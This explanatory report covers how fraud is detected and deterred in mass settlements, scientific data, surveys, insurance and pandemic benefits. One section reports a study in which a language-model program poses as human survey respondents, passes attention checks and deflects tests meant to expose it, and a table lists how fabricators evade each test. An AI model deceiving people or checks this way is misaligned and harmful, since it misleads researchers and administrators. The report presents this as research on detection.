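Over half of the plaintiffs faced more delay even without a freeze. The Los Angeles Times' *Payouts in L.A. County's $4-billion sex abuse settlement delayed* reports that the county handed over about $571 million but withheld the money for DTLA's more than 2,700 clients. Slater paused its own payments after the claims administrator began auditing some of its cases. Meisinger declined to say what prompted the audit. At that point, prosecutors had not charged any plaintiff in the settlement.

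By autumn 2026 some survivors were receiving their first payments, while both firms' clients were still waiting. The Los Angeles Times' *'Circling like sharks'* describes companies that offer survivors cash in exchange for their future instalments. More than 180 survivors had sought to sell, most for about 80% of the amount they gave up. One man with chronic kidney disease agreed to give up $90,400 for $25,000. The buyer's lawyer later called that rate a mistake and said the man would get about 72%.

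The smaller settlement went more smoothly. Daily Journal's *$828M LA County sex abuse case pays out as $4B deal falters* (2026) describes it as well prepared and reports that some plaintiffs had received up to $2 million by March 2026. Lawyers could examine each case far more closely with 414 plaintiffs than with 11,000.

### Checking the people who bring the claims

When a claim has no matching record, the probability that it is false can depend heavily on who brought it. Suppose again that 20% of claims are fabricated, out of a total of 11,000. One recruiter supplied 2,000 claims, of which 80% are false. Among the other 9,000, about 7% are false. If 40% of true residents' records are lost, a claim with no matching record is about 91% likely to be false if it came from the recruiter, compared with about 15% if it came from anyone else.

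Evidence about an intermediary is also much more recent. The abuse may have happened in 1975, but a recruiter who signed up plaintiffs in 2024 would probably have left phone records, payments and messages. Because a recruiter needs to persuade many people quickly, his clients may tell the same story. A reviewer who reads one fact sheet at a time would miss all of this.

The intermediary also has more to gain. DTLA charges 45% of any payout, or $45,000 on the $100,000 minimum, and a recruiter may need only $50 to sign someone up. A law firm could profit from false claims without knowing that recruiters had invented them.

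The best-known example of what an inquiry into intermediaries can find is a 2005 federal ruling, *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation*. Judge Janis Jack examined the lawsuits of about 10,000 people who said they had silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. More than 9,000 of them had submitted details of their diagnoses, and only 12 doctors had diagnosed them all. More than half had earlier filed claims for asbestosis, a different lung disease that rarely occurs with silicosis. In some cases, the same doctor had read a person's X-rays as asbestosis for the first lawsuit and silicosis for the second.

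A reviewer who saw only one of those diagnoses might have found nothing wrong with it. When lawyers questioned the doctors, one doctor withdrew thousands of diagnoses, saying he had not meant to diagnose anyone. Jack concluded that the diagnoses were "manufactured for money". But she had no jurisdiction over most of the cases, so she returned those to state courts without rejecting the claims, and some of the plaintiffs may have been ill.

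The settlement over the diet drugs known as fen-phen, which could damage heart valves, had a similar problem. Claimants for the larger payments needed a cardiologist to certify an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In 2002 Judge Harvey Bartle found that two cardiologists had no reasonable medical basis for claims they had certified for two law firms, and he ordered an audit of every claim in that group. He soon ordered audits of all the other claims for serious heart damage. A federal jury later convicted another cardiologist, Abdur Razzak Tai, of fraud over false reports for the settlement. The fen-phen auditors could have a second cardiologist measure the same scan again, an advantage that Los Angeles lacks.

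After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Texas lawyer Mikal Watts filed claims against BP on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Prosecutors alleged that many of the clients were invented or had never agreed to let him represent them. In 2016 a federal jury convicted people who had helped collect the names, but it acquitted Watts and two people who worked with him. A list full of false names therefore does not prove that the lawyer who filed it knew they were false.

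There were earlier signs of trouble at Slater, one of the two largest firms in the Los Angeles case. Slater also represented roughly 14,000 people who said they had been abused in the Boy Scouts of America. In 2025 Barbara Houser, the retired judge who runs the Boy Scouts compensation trust, asked for an independent audit of the firm's claims because of "procedural and factual problems". Slater said it was working to fix them. The problems may not have been fraud, since a firm that takes on too many clients can also make honest mistakes.

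DTLA complains that it has faced far more scrutiny than its competitors. In Fox News' *80% of claims in America's largest sexual abuse settlement in history*, the firm says that it paid for an outside auditor to interview every client in more than 1,000 of its cases, and that no other firm has undergone the same. The complaint is reasonable, because reviewers who examine only the firm that reporters have already exposed can't tell whether its rate of false claims is unusual. A random sample of claims from each large firm would allow a fair comparison. Fifty well-examined claims per firm would be enough to distinguish a false-claim rate of 80% from one of 7%, but not 20% from 15%.

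Even if a firm gets a bad result, the administrator would still need to decide its honest clients' claims individually. In the example above, 400 of the recruiter's 2,000 clients told the truth, and an administrator that rejected everyone on his list would reject those 400 for something he had done.

### Interviews, oaths and offers of leniency

Both men who told reporters they had lied got past a short phone interview. DTLA's lead lawyer on these cases said that therapy protected the firm from fraud because its doctors would identify false claims. But a therapist can judge only whether an account is believable and whether the distress seems real. Four clients told reporters they had not heard from the firm since the day they signed up.

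A longer interview could test facts that a false claimant would struggle to guess, such as the layout of a dormitory, how staff ran the showers or what the children ate. The interviewer would need to compare the answers with old floor plans, staff lists or the memories of other residents. The questions would soon leak to recruiters, so the interviewer would have to vary them. Mistakes are poor evidence of lying when a 60-year-old is describing a few weeks at the age of nine. An accurate description is more informative, but it only shows that the person was probably there.

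Requiring claimants to swear to their accounts makes lying a crime, but this deters people only if they think someone could prove the lie. Proof is often impossible when the claimant's account is the main evidence. A sworn statement is useful mainly because it commits the claimant to a detailed version of events, which investigators can compare with records or later testimony.

The Los Angeles Times describes a dispute in which outside records were more useful than an oath. A DTLA client signed a sworn declaration that a reporter had pretended to work for the law firm. The newspaper says the client had saved the reporter's number under "LA TIMES", posed for its photographer and sent messages asking when the article would run. The newspaper was defending itself, but a third party could check evidence such as phone records and emails.

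Hochman has offered leniency to people who admit to false claims. KFI AM 640's *LA County DA Probes Fraud in Sex Abuse Settlement Claims* (2025) calls the offer "use immunity", meaning prosecutors will not use a person's statements against them but could still bring charges. In return, claimants must tell the truth and describe everyone who recruited them. Pasadena Now's *District Attorney Hochman Launches Criminal Probe Into Alleged Fraud* reports that the offer excludes lawyers, doctors and recruiters. This exclusion is sensible because one claimant's evidence against a recruiter could expose hundreds of false claims.

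The offer is not very attractive to the claimants themselves. If a DTLA client with an invented claim withdraws, he gives up at least $55,000 after the firm's fee, and prosecutors could still charge him. If he stays and the reviewing judge believes his claim is fraudulent, the settlement rules still allow the county to pay him $50,000. False claimants would have a much better reason to come forward if they received full immunity for withdrawing before a deadline and if claims the judge believes are fraudulent received no payment.

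A genuine survivor may withdraw his claim because he is tired of telling the story or afraid that prosecutors will call him a fraud, so a withdrawal doesn't prove that the claim was false. Someone who confesses to making a false claim has a reason to exaggerate the recruiter's part, so investigators should check his account against phone and payment records before they use it to question other people's claims.

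## Can statistical patterns show that data were made up?

An administrator who has no custody record or payroll file to check claims against can still examine the numbers in the claims. People who invent numbers, or generate them with simple software, tend to leave patterns that real events don't produce. Tests for these patterns need many values, because a single odometer reading of 17,498 miles looks as normal as any other. They can therefore discredit a whole file without showing which entries are false.

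### Digit tests

The best-known test uses Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that span several powers of ten, such as town populations, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. A quantity that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs to grow only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with a first digit of 1 than with a first digit of 9. Someone who invents amounts and spreads the first digits evenly would start only 11% of them with 1.

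Many genuine datasets do not follow Benford's law, including numbers with a narrow range, such as adults' heights, and amounts fixed by rules. The UN Compensation Commission, for example, made payments of $2,500, $4,000, $5,000 and $8,000, none of which starts with 1. In a file of a million claims, even a trivial departure from the law will be statistically significant.

Last digits need a different test. When people copy large numbers from a meter, each last digit should appear about 10% of the time. When people estimate, they round, so 0 and 5 appear more often. An even spread of last digits is therefore normal in meter readings but suspicious in estimates, so an administrator has to know how people got their numbers to interpret the result.

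### The car-mileage data

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a paper claiming that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration before filling in a form rather than after. One of its three studies used forms from 13,488 customers of an American car insurer, who reported odometer readings for up to four cars. Low mileage can mean a cheaper policy, so customers have a reason to under-report. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles since their previous reading, 10% more than the 23,671 miles for those who signed at the bottom.

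In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), the original authors and two others reported that the groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. They suspected that the insurer had not assigned customers to the groups at random, and they posted the data online. A team of anonymous researchers found much bigger problems in the data and published their findings in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog where the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson examine published research.

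Most people drive a moderate distance and few drive very little or a great deal. In the posted file, the distances were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles. For customers' first cars, 136 people had driven between 5,000 and 5,500 miles and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000. A perfectly even spread would put about 135 in each 500-mile band. Nobody had driven more than 50,000 miles, although 1,339 people had driven between 45,000 and 50,000. A spreadsheet formula that picks random whole numbers up to 50,000 would produce this pattern. If the insurer had removed higher values, that would explain the cutoff but not the even spread below it.

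Benford's law would have been little help here. If mileages are spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, about 22% start with each digit from 1 to 4 and about 2% with each digit from 5 to 9, which doesn't fit the law. But genuine mileages that cluster between 10,000 and 20,000 wouldn't fit it either.

The new readings also lacked the rounding expected when people write large numbers by hand. Customers' earlier readings included many multiples of 100 and 1,000, but in the new readings these were no more common than other numbers. Adding a random number to each earlier reading would have removed the rounding.

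The earlier odometer readings for customers' first cars were in two fonts, with exactly 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Calibri rows tended to have a close match in Cambria, with an earlier reading up to 1,000 miles higher. All 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a Cambria customer who matched this closely on every car. Data Colada ran a million simulations, and chance never made the two halves this similar. The Calibri readings included round numbers but the Cambria readings did not, which suggests that someone copied the Calibri rows and added a random number to each reading.

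The even spread, the sudden stop at 50,000 and the missing rounding could all come from one spreadsheet formula, so they count as one strong piece of evidence, and the twins are a second. Together they make an innocent explanation very unlikely. But they don't explain the paper's main result, because a simple random formula would have given both groups an average of about 25,000 miles. Someone must have done something else to create the difference between the groups, and Data Colada could not tell what.

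### Who changed the file

Data Colada said that the data could not show who had fabricated them. Ariely was the only author in contact with the insurer, so it could have been Ariely, someone in his lab or someone at the insurer. The file's properties listed Ariely as its creator, but this is weak evidence because anyone who pastes someone else's data into a new spreadsheet is listed as its creator. Poets&Quants' *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of Tampering With Data* (2026) reports that he denied fabricating the data and said he had only passed along the insurer's file.

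The Hartford, the insurer, told NPR that it had sent Ariely data on about 3,700 policies (Fountain, 2023, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*). The company said that someone had manipulated its data and added "synthesized or fabricated data". If its count is right, copying every row once would have produced only about 7,400 rows, so thousands more must have come from somewhere else. The Hartford had an interest in clearing itself, and it did not identify who had made the changes.

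Duke, Ariely's university, investigated for almost three years. Ariely (2024) writes in *About the investigation of my work* that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but said he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. According to one posted copy of his statement, Duke approved it. Poets&Quants reports that Duke has repeatedly declined to confirm or describe the findings.

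The journal withdrew the paper without needing to know who was responsible. According to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*, Ariely and his colleagues announced in August 2021 that they would retract it. The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) on 13 September.

Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later alleged separate tampering in one of the paper's laboratory studies. Investigators had better evidence there because they could compare the published data with a file from a research assistant. Data Colada says that many values had changed in the hypothesis's favor. Gino has denied manipulating the data, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Battling in Court and on Campus*. Simonsohn (2026) notes in *Metadata Falsificada* that her lawsuit against Harvard was still open in July 2026, with a trial scheduled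 for December.

### Does signing first make people more honest?

Signing first could still work even if data supporting it were fabricated, so the idea needed its own test. Kristal and colleagues ran six studies with 5,794 participants, who could earn more by exaggerating their results on tasks such as rolling dice or solving anagrams. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of the studies.

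The sixth study repeated the first laboratory experiment from 2012 with 1,235 people instead of 101. In the original, signing first had reduced exaggeration by about one standard deviation, a very large effect. In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. More than half of the people who signed last overstated their results, so there was enough cheating for a reduction to show. Kristal and colleagues also cite a trial by a British local authority that found no significant difference.

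These results are strong evidence against moving the signature line. They do not show whether asking for a signature at all makes people more honest, because most of the studies only compared two positions for the signature line.

### Fields that should rise and fall together

Genuine answers from one person are usually related, and someone who invents each answer separately can easily forget this. Data Colada applied this idea in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) to a 2002 study of procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Sixty people proofread three similar documents, and those with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly did much better than those with one final deadline.

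People who do well on one proofreading task should do well on the next. When two economists repeated the experiment, the correlations between people's scores on the three documents ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. In the original data, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. Ratings of how much people liked the task and how interesting they found it were almost perfectly correlated in the repeat but unrelated in the original data.

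The file failed other tests too. Of the 20 people with one final deadline, 18 had the same scores on all three documents as another person whose ID number was exactly ten away. Only 11.7% of people's estimates of how many minutes they had spent were round numbers, compared with 85% when the experiment was repeated. The repeat was valuable because it showed how often people round when they answer the same questions honestly, which a critic would otherwise have had to guess.

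The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, two days after the post appeared. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, had asked for the retraction in July. Ariely said that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how this had happened.

### Near-identical survey interviews

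An interviewer can make up data by copying a real interview and changing a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins point out in *Don't Get Duped* that such copies keep the expected relationships between answers and can also pass a Benford's law test. They proposed comparing every respondent with every other, much as record linkage compares claims. They considered a survey suspect if more than 5% of its respondents matched someone else on more than 85% of the questions. Nearly one in five of the international surveys they examined reached the 5% level.

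They based the 85% limit partly on 100,000 simulated surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions. No pair of respondents exceeded it. But each simulated answer was apparently as likely to be yes as no. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, a reply from the Pew Research Center, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) objected that real populations agree on many things.

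A small increase in how often people agree greatly increases the number of matches. If opinion splits evenly on every question, two strangers have a 50% chance of agreeing on each one, and about one pair in 24 trillion would agree on more than 85 out of 100. If 82% of people give the popular answer to each question, two strangers agree about 70% of the time, and about one pair in 6,400 would match. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so about 79 pairs of honest respondents would exceed the 85% limit. Checking for matches could easily flag more than 5% of the sample, unless the same few people accounted for most of them.

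Shorter questionnaires, larger samples and questions with fewer possible answers all increase the number of honest matches as well. Simmons and colleagues found them in American telephone surveys that they had little reason to distrust, because supervisors monitored the calls:

| Respondents | Share who matched someone else on more than 85% of questions |
|---|---|
| July 2015 political survey | 13% |
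| 2014 political polarization survey | 39% |
| Mormons in a religion survey | 39% |
| Atheists in the same survey | 33% |
| Jews in the same survey | 1% |

Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey is not necessarily fraudulent. He also reported that the method had helped the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, find a small group of fabricated interviews. Near matches are a useful reason to investigate, but Simmons and colleagues show that no single cutoff can separate honest surveys from faked ones. The one-in-five figure is therefore weak evidence of how common fabrication is.

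It would be better to compare interviewers within one survey. When Simmons and colleagues split the religion survey by the three firms that conducted it, the share of near matches was similar for each, between 4% and 7%. If the population agrees on most things, the share should be higher for every firm, while an interviewer who copies answers would raise it for only one. Interviewers who work in different neighbourhoods may still get different results honestly, so the final check would be to call some respondents or listen to recordings.

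### Machine-written survey answers

A language model can make up survey answers without copying a real interview. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. It gave OpenAI's o4-mini model an invented person's age, education, income and other details, along with the answers given so far. The program also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed its answers one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

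Westwood tested the program on 20 attention checks, which are questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and simple bots. He ran each one 300 times with a new invented person. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Other tests try to expose a machine by asking for something few people can do, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. The program declined these requests 97.7% of the time.

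The answers looked less convincing as a group. None of the invented people under 30 owned a home, which would be odd in a real sample of Americans. On a scale that measures people's appetite for chaos, the program never agreed with two of the statements. An administrator might notice such patterns across hundreds of responses from one model, but Westwood says he could fix the second pattern with a simple change to his instructions. He also calculated that only 10 to 52 fake responses would have reversed the leader in national polls of about 1,600 people each from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. Someone who wants settlement money has to file many more fake claims, which gives an administrator more to examine.

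*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood showed only that a program could complete a survey when someone gave it the link. Survey companies also check devices, account histories and behaviour across many surveys, and Westwood did not test whether the program could get past those checks. The reply also criticises him for withholding his code, which prevents anyone else from reproducing the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One author of the reply works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

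Prolific also paid for a study of how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI programs and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Because the trial included only 124 human surveys, the tool could still wrongly flag about 2% of human responses, so everything it flagged at the 12 companies could have come from honest people. It may also have missed programs better disguised than the ones Prolific tested. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool.

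Some apparent bots are people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global trade in which people, often with little English, fill out surveys for money. Honest people also use chatbots. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. A genuine claimant could likewise use AI to describe a real loss, so machine-written text is poor evidence that a claim is false.

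### Tests that assume a careless fabricator

Most of these tests catch a specific mistake, and a fabricator who has read about the test can avoid it:

| Test | Mistake it catches | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| First digits | Choosing invented amounts too evenly | Start from genuine amounts |
| Rounding | Passing off random numbers as people's estimates | Round most of them |
| Distribution | Picking numbers evenly from a fixed range | Imitate a published distribution |
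| Related fields | Inventing each answer separately | Copy whole records |
| Near-duplicates | Changing too little in each copy | Change more answers |
| Attention checks | Answering without reading the question | Use a language model |

Fabricators who copied whole records kept the relationships between answers but created near-duplicates. If they changed the copies at random to hide the duplication, they weakened those relationships. A language model can now write a new, consistent set of answers every time, which makes it easier to avoid both near-duplicates and weakened relationships.

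The tests take little effort to run, and the mileage file shows that even data in a famous paper can fail them badly. But a file that passes may be genuine, or it may have been made up by someone more careful. To find out which, an administrator needs evidence that a fabricator would not have controlled, such as the insurer's original file or a phone call to the person who supposedly gave the answers.

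## Do audits, penalties and outside records make reports more truthful?

Statistical tests examine claims that people have already filed. An administrator can also try to change what people file, by making false claims harder to submit, less likely to succeed or more costly to be caught with. Four quantities describe the claimant's choice: the payment *G*, the probability *p* that the administrator detects a false claim, the penalty *F* for being caught, and the cost *c* of filing. For someone who cares only about money, a false claim pays when

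(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *c*

### Detection without a penalty

Suppose a settlement pays $5 per claim and its screen catches 90% of false claims. Someone who files under invented names through a proxy loses nothing when the screen catches a claim, so *F* is zero and each claim earns him 50 cents on average. He profits if filing a claim costs him less than 50 cents, and software can fill in a web form for far less than that.

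The administrator could raise the cost of filing by asking for documents. This would have to cost the fraudster more than 50 cents but an honest buyer less than $5, since the buyer wouldn't bother to claim if it cost more. Software usually fills in forms more cheaply than people do, so there may be no requirement that meets both conditions.

If the administrator can identify the filer and fine him $1,000, the same false claim loses him about $900 on average. Even a 1% chance of detection would make it unprofitable. When filing costs almost nothing, the detection probability needed to deter a false claim is *G*/(*G* + *F*), where *G* is the gain from an undetected claim and *F* is the fine. Here that is about 0.5%, so checking one claim in 200 would be enough. Without the fine, even a screen that catches nine in ten false claims does not deter an anonymous filer.

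In the alleged New York scheme, the helper's pay came to only about 2% of the takings. Punishment and other expenses aside, settlement administrators would have had to cut the man's success rate by a factor of about 45 before the scheme lost money.

In Los Angeles, the county could choose to pay $50,000 to a claimant whom the reviewing judge disbelieved, so the penalty could be negative. If the county paid, no detection rate could make a false claim unprofitable without a criminal prosecution.

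Most people don't cheat every time they would gain from it. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) account for this in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, a study of insurance fraud, by giving each policyholder a moral cost of lying. As detection becomes more likely, people with stronger scruples stop cheating first. If there is no fine, someone with no scruples will cheat unless detection is certain. Moving the signature to the top of the form, one way an administrator might try to raise the moral cost, made no detectable difference in the replications.

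Deterrence also depends on how likely people think they are to be audited. Dionne and colleagues consider policyholders who don't know the audit rate and estimate it from what happened to other people's claims. An audit that catches a false claim can discourage later ones only if other people hear about it.

### Why it can be best to verify only some reports

The idea that an administrator should sometimes leave reports unchecked comes from the economics of costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two people who agree to share a risk. One knows how much he has lost, and the other can learn the amount only through a costly check. They decide in advance which reports to verify and how much one will pay the other in each case.

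If the parties to an agreement don't verify reports of losses within some range, the payment must be the same throughout that range. Otherwise the person who knows the actual loss would report whichever amount earned him the most. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best agreement is to verify only large losses.

Many insurance policies avoid the expense of verifying small losses. With a $500 deductible, a customer bears a $300 loss himself, so the insurer doesn't spend $200 confirming it. The UN Compensation Commission's fixed sums worked on the same principle.

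That version of the theory still verifies every large loss. Townsend went on to show that random checks can do better, because the threat of a check can keep people honest even when most reports escape one. Suppose a false claim pays $1,000, the penalty is another $1,000 and each investigation costs $200:

| Share of claims investigated | Penalty | Average gain from lying | Cost of investigations per claim filed |
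|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $200 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $0 | $100 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $0 | $20 |

Investigating slightly more than half of the claims deters lying at about half the cost of investigating them all. With a $9,000 penalty, investigating slightly more than one in ten is enough. Townsend noted that with a severe enough punishment, the probability of investigating a claim could fall almost to zero.

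A claimant can't pay a penalty worth more than he owns. Townsend also assumed that verification always reveals the truth, but real investigators make mistakes, so very large penalties can ruin honest people wrongly found to have committed fraud.

The administrator must also keep auditing after the threat of audits has made claimants truthful. If nobody lies, audits find no fraud, and an agency that judges audits by how much fraud they find will be tempted to stop them. If it does, false claims will become profitable again once claimants notice.

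### The Danish tax experiment

Tax returns are a good test of these ideas because they include both income that employers and banks also report and income that only the taxpayer reports. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

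The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but a great deal on income that taxpayers reported themselves. A 2010 working-paper version put the rates at 0.3% and 37%. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall rate was only about 2%.

The deterrence formula explains the gap well. An employee who leaves out his salary is almost certain to be caught, because the tax authority can compare his return with his employer's report. If he leaves out a cash payment for private work, the authority may need an audit to find it. The low overall rate is weak evidence that Danes are unusually honest, since most of them had little opportunity to cheat.

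People also declared more self-reported income the year after the authority audited them, as did people who received a threatening letter. A letter warning of a certain audit had more effect than one warning of a 50% chance. Neither audits nor letters changed the income that third parties reported, which was already accurate.

Even a thorough audit can miss cash, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably above 37%. The 0.3% may also be too low, because an employer and a worker who agree to hide part of a wage will file matching but false reports.

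Later experiments tested what happens when only some of a firm's sales leave an outside record. In Chile, Dina Pomeranz studied letters warning firms that their value-added tax would be monitored more closely. The letters had more effect on reported sales to consumers than on reported sales to other firms. Business buyers need an invoice to reclaim the tax, which creates a record of the sale, while consumers have little reason to keep a receipt. This supports the Danish result in a country with weaker tax enforcement.

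In an experiment in Ecuador, Paul Carrillo, Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found that using outside records brought in little extra tax. When the tax authority told firms that these records showed more revenue than they had declared, the firms raised their declared revenue. But for every additional dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of additional costs, which the authority found harder to verify. Similarly, if a compensation fund checks wages against payroll files, claimants could exaggerate their lost property instead, for which the fund has no outside record.

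### Random and risk-based audits

When no outside record exists, an administrator has to choose which claims to investigate by hand. Dionne and colleagues studied this choice using car theft and collision claims from a large European insurer. Claims handlers had referred 857 suspicious files to a special investigation unit, which classified 673 (79%) as established or suspected fraud. The researchers also checked about 1,000 randomly chosen files that the insurer had not suspected, and 55 of them (5.5%) contained some indication of fraud.

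A suspicious file was therefore about 14 times as likely to show signs of fraud as an unsuspected one. But most claims are unsuspected. The insurer handled about 500,000 claims in the period Dionne and colleagues used to estimate savings, and 5.5% of those is 27,500. The random sample suggests that the handlers were overlooking far more fraud than they referred, although signs of fraud are not proof.

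To improve on the handlers' judgement, Dionne and colleagues identified 13 yes-or-no warning signs, which they call red flags. They ranked the 8,192 possible combinations of flags by how much more often each appeared in fraudulent claims than in honest ones, then looked for the cutoff for investigating claims that would cost the insurer least. An investigation cost €280, the average claim was €1,284, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent.

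The best cutoff would send 9.23% of claims for investigation, including 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones. After investigation costs, the insurer would save an estimated €21 million of the €51 million it was losing to fraud. The estimate assumes that investigators are always right, but it leaves out any deterrent effect.

Ignoring deterrence, an investigation pays for itself when the chance of fraud is above €280/€1,284, or about 22%. Dionne and colleagues show that an insurer may gain from investigating claims below that level, because investigations discourage other people from filing false claims. They conclude that an investigation unit should not be run as a profit centre. They also advise against a flat bonus for each fraud caught, since investigators would concentrate on the easiest groups and neglect the rest.

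In their model, an insurer that uses red flags to decide which claims to investigate doesn't also need to choose at random. A claimant who can't see or fully control the flags doesn't know whether the insurer will investigate him, so a fixed rule already seems random to him. But the model assumes that the insurer knows how often each flag appears in fraudulent and honest claims. A real administrator has to learn those frequencies from the claims it has investigated.

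Investigating only flagged claims shows which flags cause false alarms but not which frauds raise no flag. Dionne and colleagues built the insurer's fraud score from the 673 frauds that handlers had already suspected, and left out the 55 doubtful files from the random group. This was reasonable because the signs of fraud in those files were unconfirmed, but it meant the score could not reflect the kind of fraud the handlers had missed.

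Fraudsters also learn to avoid the flags. Suppose a flag appears in 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. By Dionne and colleagues' test, it remains useful until more than five in six fraudsters can avoid triggering it. But an administrator that relies on the flag to choose its cases would see fewer flagged claims and could mistake that for a fall in fraud.

Adding some random audits would solve this problem while only slightly reducing the number of frauds caught. With 500,000 claims, the insurer's best cutoff would lead to about 46,000 investigations and catch about 26,800 fraudulent claims. Suppose the insurer skipped the 1,000 flagged claims with the lowest scores, of which roughly 220 would be fraudulent, and investigated 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims instead. If the score worked as expected, about 29 of those would be fraudulent. The insurer would catch about 190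 fewer frauds, or 0.7% of the 26,800, but could estimate that it was missing between about 8,000 and 18,000. If the random sample contained 100 frauds, the insurer would know that its score was not working as expected.

These random audits would be useful mainly for the information they provide. They would do little to deter false claims. An unflagged claim would have about a 1 in 450 chance of being selected, so the penalty would have to be about €580,000 to deter someone from making a false claim of average size. The targeted audits would still catch most of the fraud and provide most of the deterrence.

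Targeting also disadvantages some honest people. The best audit rate was 6.4% for policyholders with neither of two personal characteristics that predicted fraud, and 15.8% for those with one of them. An honest person in the second group would therefore be more likely to be investigated because other people with the same characteristic had committed fraud.

### Self-certification in American pandemic relief

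In 2020 the United States paid some unemployment benefits before checking claims, relying on applicants' own statements. States normally use wage records from employers, who can also dispute a former worker's account of why the job ended. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, one of four emergency programmes Congress added that year, covered self-employed people and others whose work often didn't appear in those records.

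Applicants to that programme could at first certify their own eligibility without proving that they had worked. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring proof. It had also offered to pay the full cost of the first week of benefits in states that dropped their usual unpaid waiting week, which left those states less time to check claims before paying. Many applicants urgently needed the money, so slower payments would have caused hardship.

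GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 was likely between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and built a statistical model from data on claims and economic conditions. The range allows for sampling error and uncertainty about which sampled payments were fraudulent.

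The Labor Department replied that GAO's method "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department did not dispute that fraud was widespread early in the pandemic. GAO stood by its estimate but said that probably no one would ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty.

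Much smaller official figures describe only part of the problem:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $2.2 billion | Payment errors that the Labor Department reported in 2022 as likely fraud, leaving out the four emergency programmes |
| $5.3 billion | Overpayments that states had identified as fraudulent from March 2020 to March 2023 |
| Over $60 billion | GAO's earlier estimate, based on the low end of the fraud rate in the regular programme |
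| $100–135 billion | GAO's later estimate for the regular and emergency programmes together |

GAO had urged caution about its $60 billion estimate because the estimate applied a rate from the regular programme to programmes with different rules. The later estimate is better evidence because GAO examined actual payments. But it combines all the programmes, so it doesn't show how much of the fraud resulted from self-certification. Criminals also used stolen identities to claim regular benefits.

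States recovered very little by checking claims after payment. If GAO's estimate of the total fraud is right, they had identified 4% to 5% of it by May 2023 and recovered about 1%. With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty would have to be 19 times the payment to make a false claim unprofitable, and few fraudsters faced a penalty near that size. The Labor Department's inspector general had secured over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023. If the average false claim collected $10,000, there were at least 10 million false claims, or more than 8,000 for each charge.

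Comparing identity data before payment could have stopped a much larger share. In September 2022 the inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent benefits paid on Social Security numbers with one of four warning signs. About $29 billion went to numbers used to claim benefits in more than one state, and about $16 billion to numbers linked to suspicious email addresses. Numbers belonging to dead people and federal prisoners accounted for only about $0.4 billion.

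The most valuable check was therefore a search for duplicates across states, which no state could do with its own records alone. Checking claims against lists of deaths and prisoners is easy and catches embarrassing cases, but it would have flagged less than 1% of the suspicious money. All of the $45.6 billion is flagged payments, not proven fraud. Some people who claimed in two states may have moved, and others may have been honest workers whose numbers a thief had also used.

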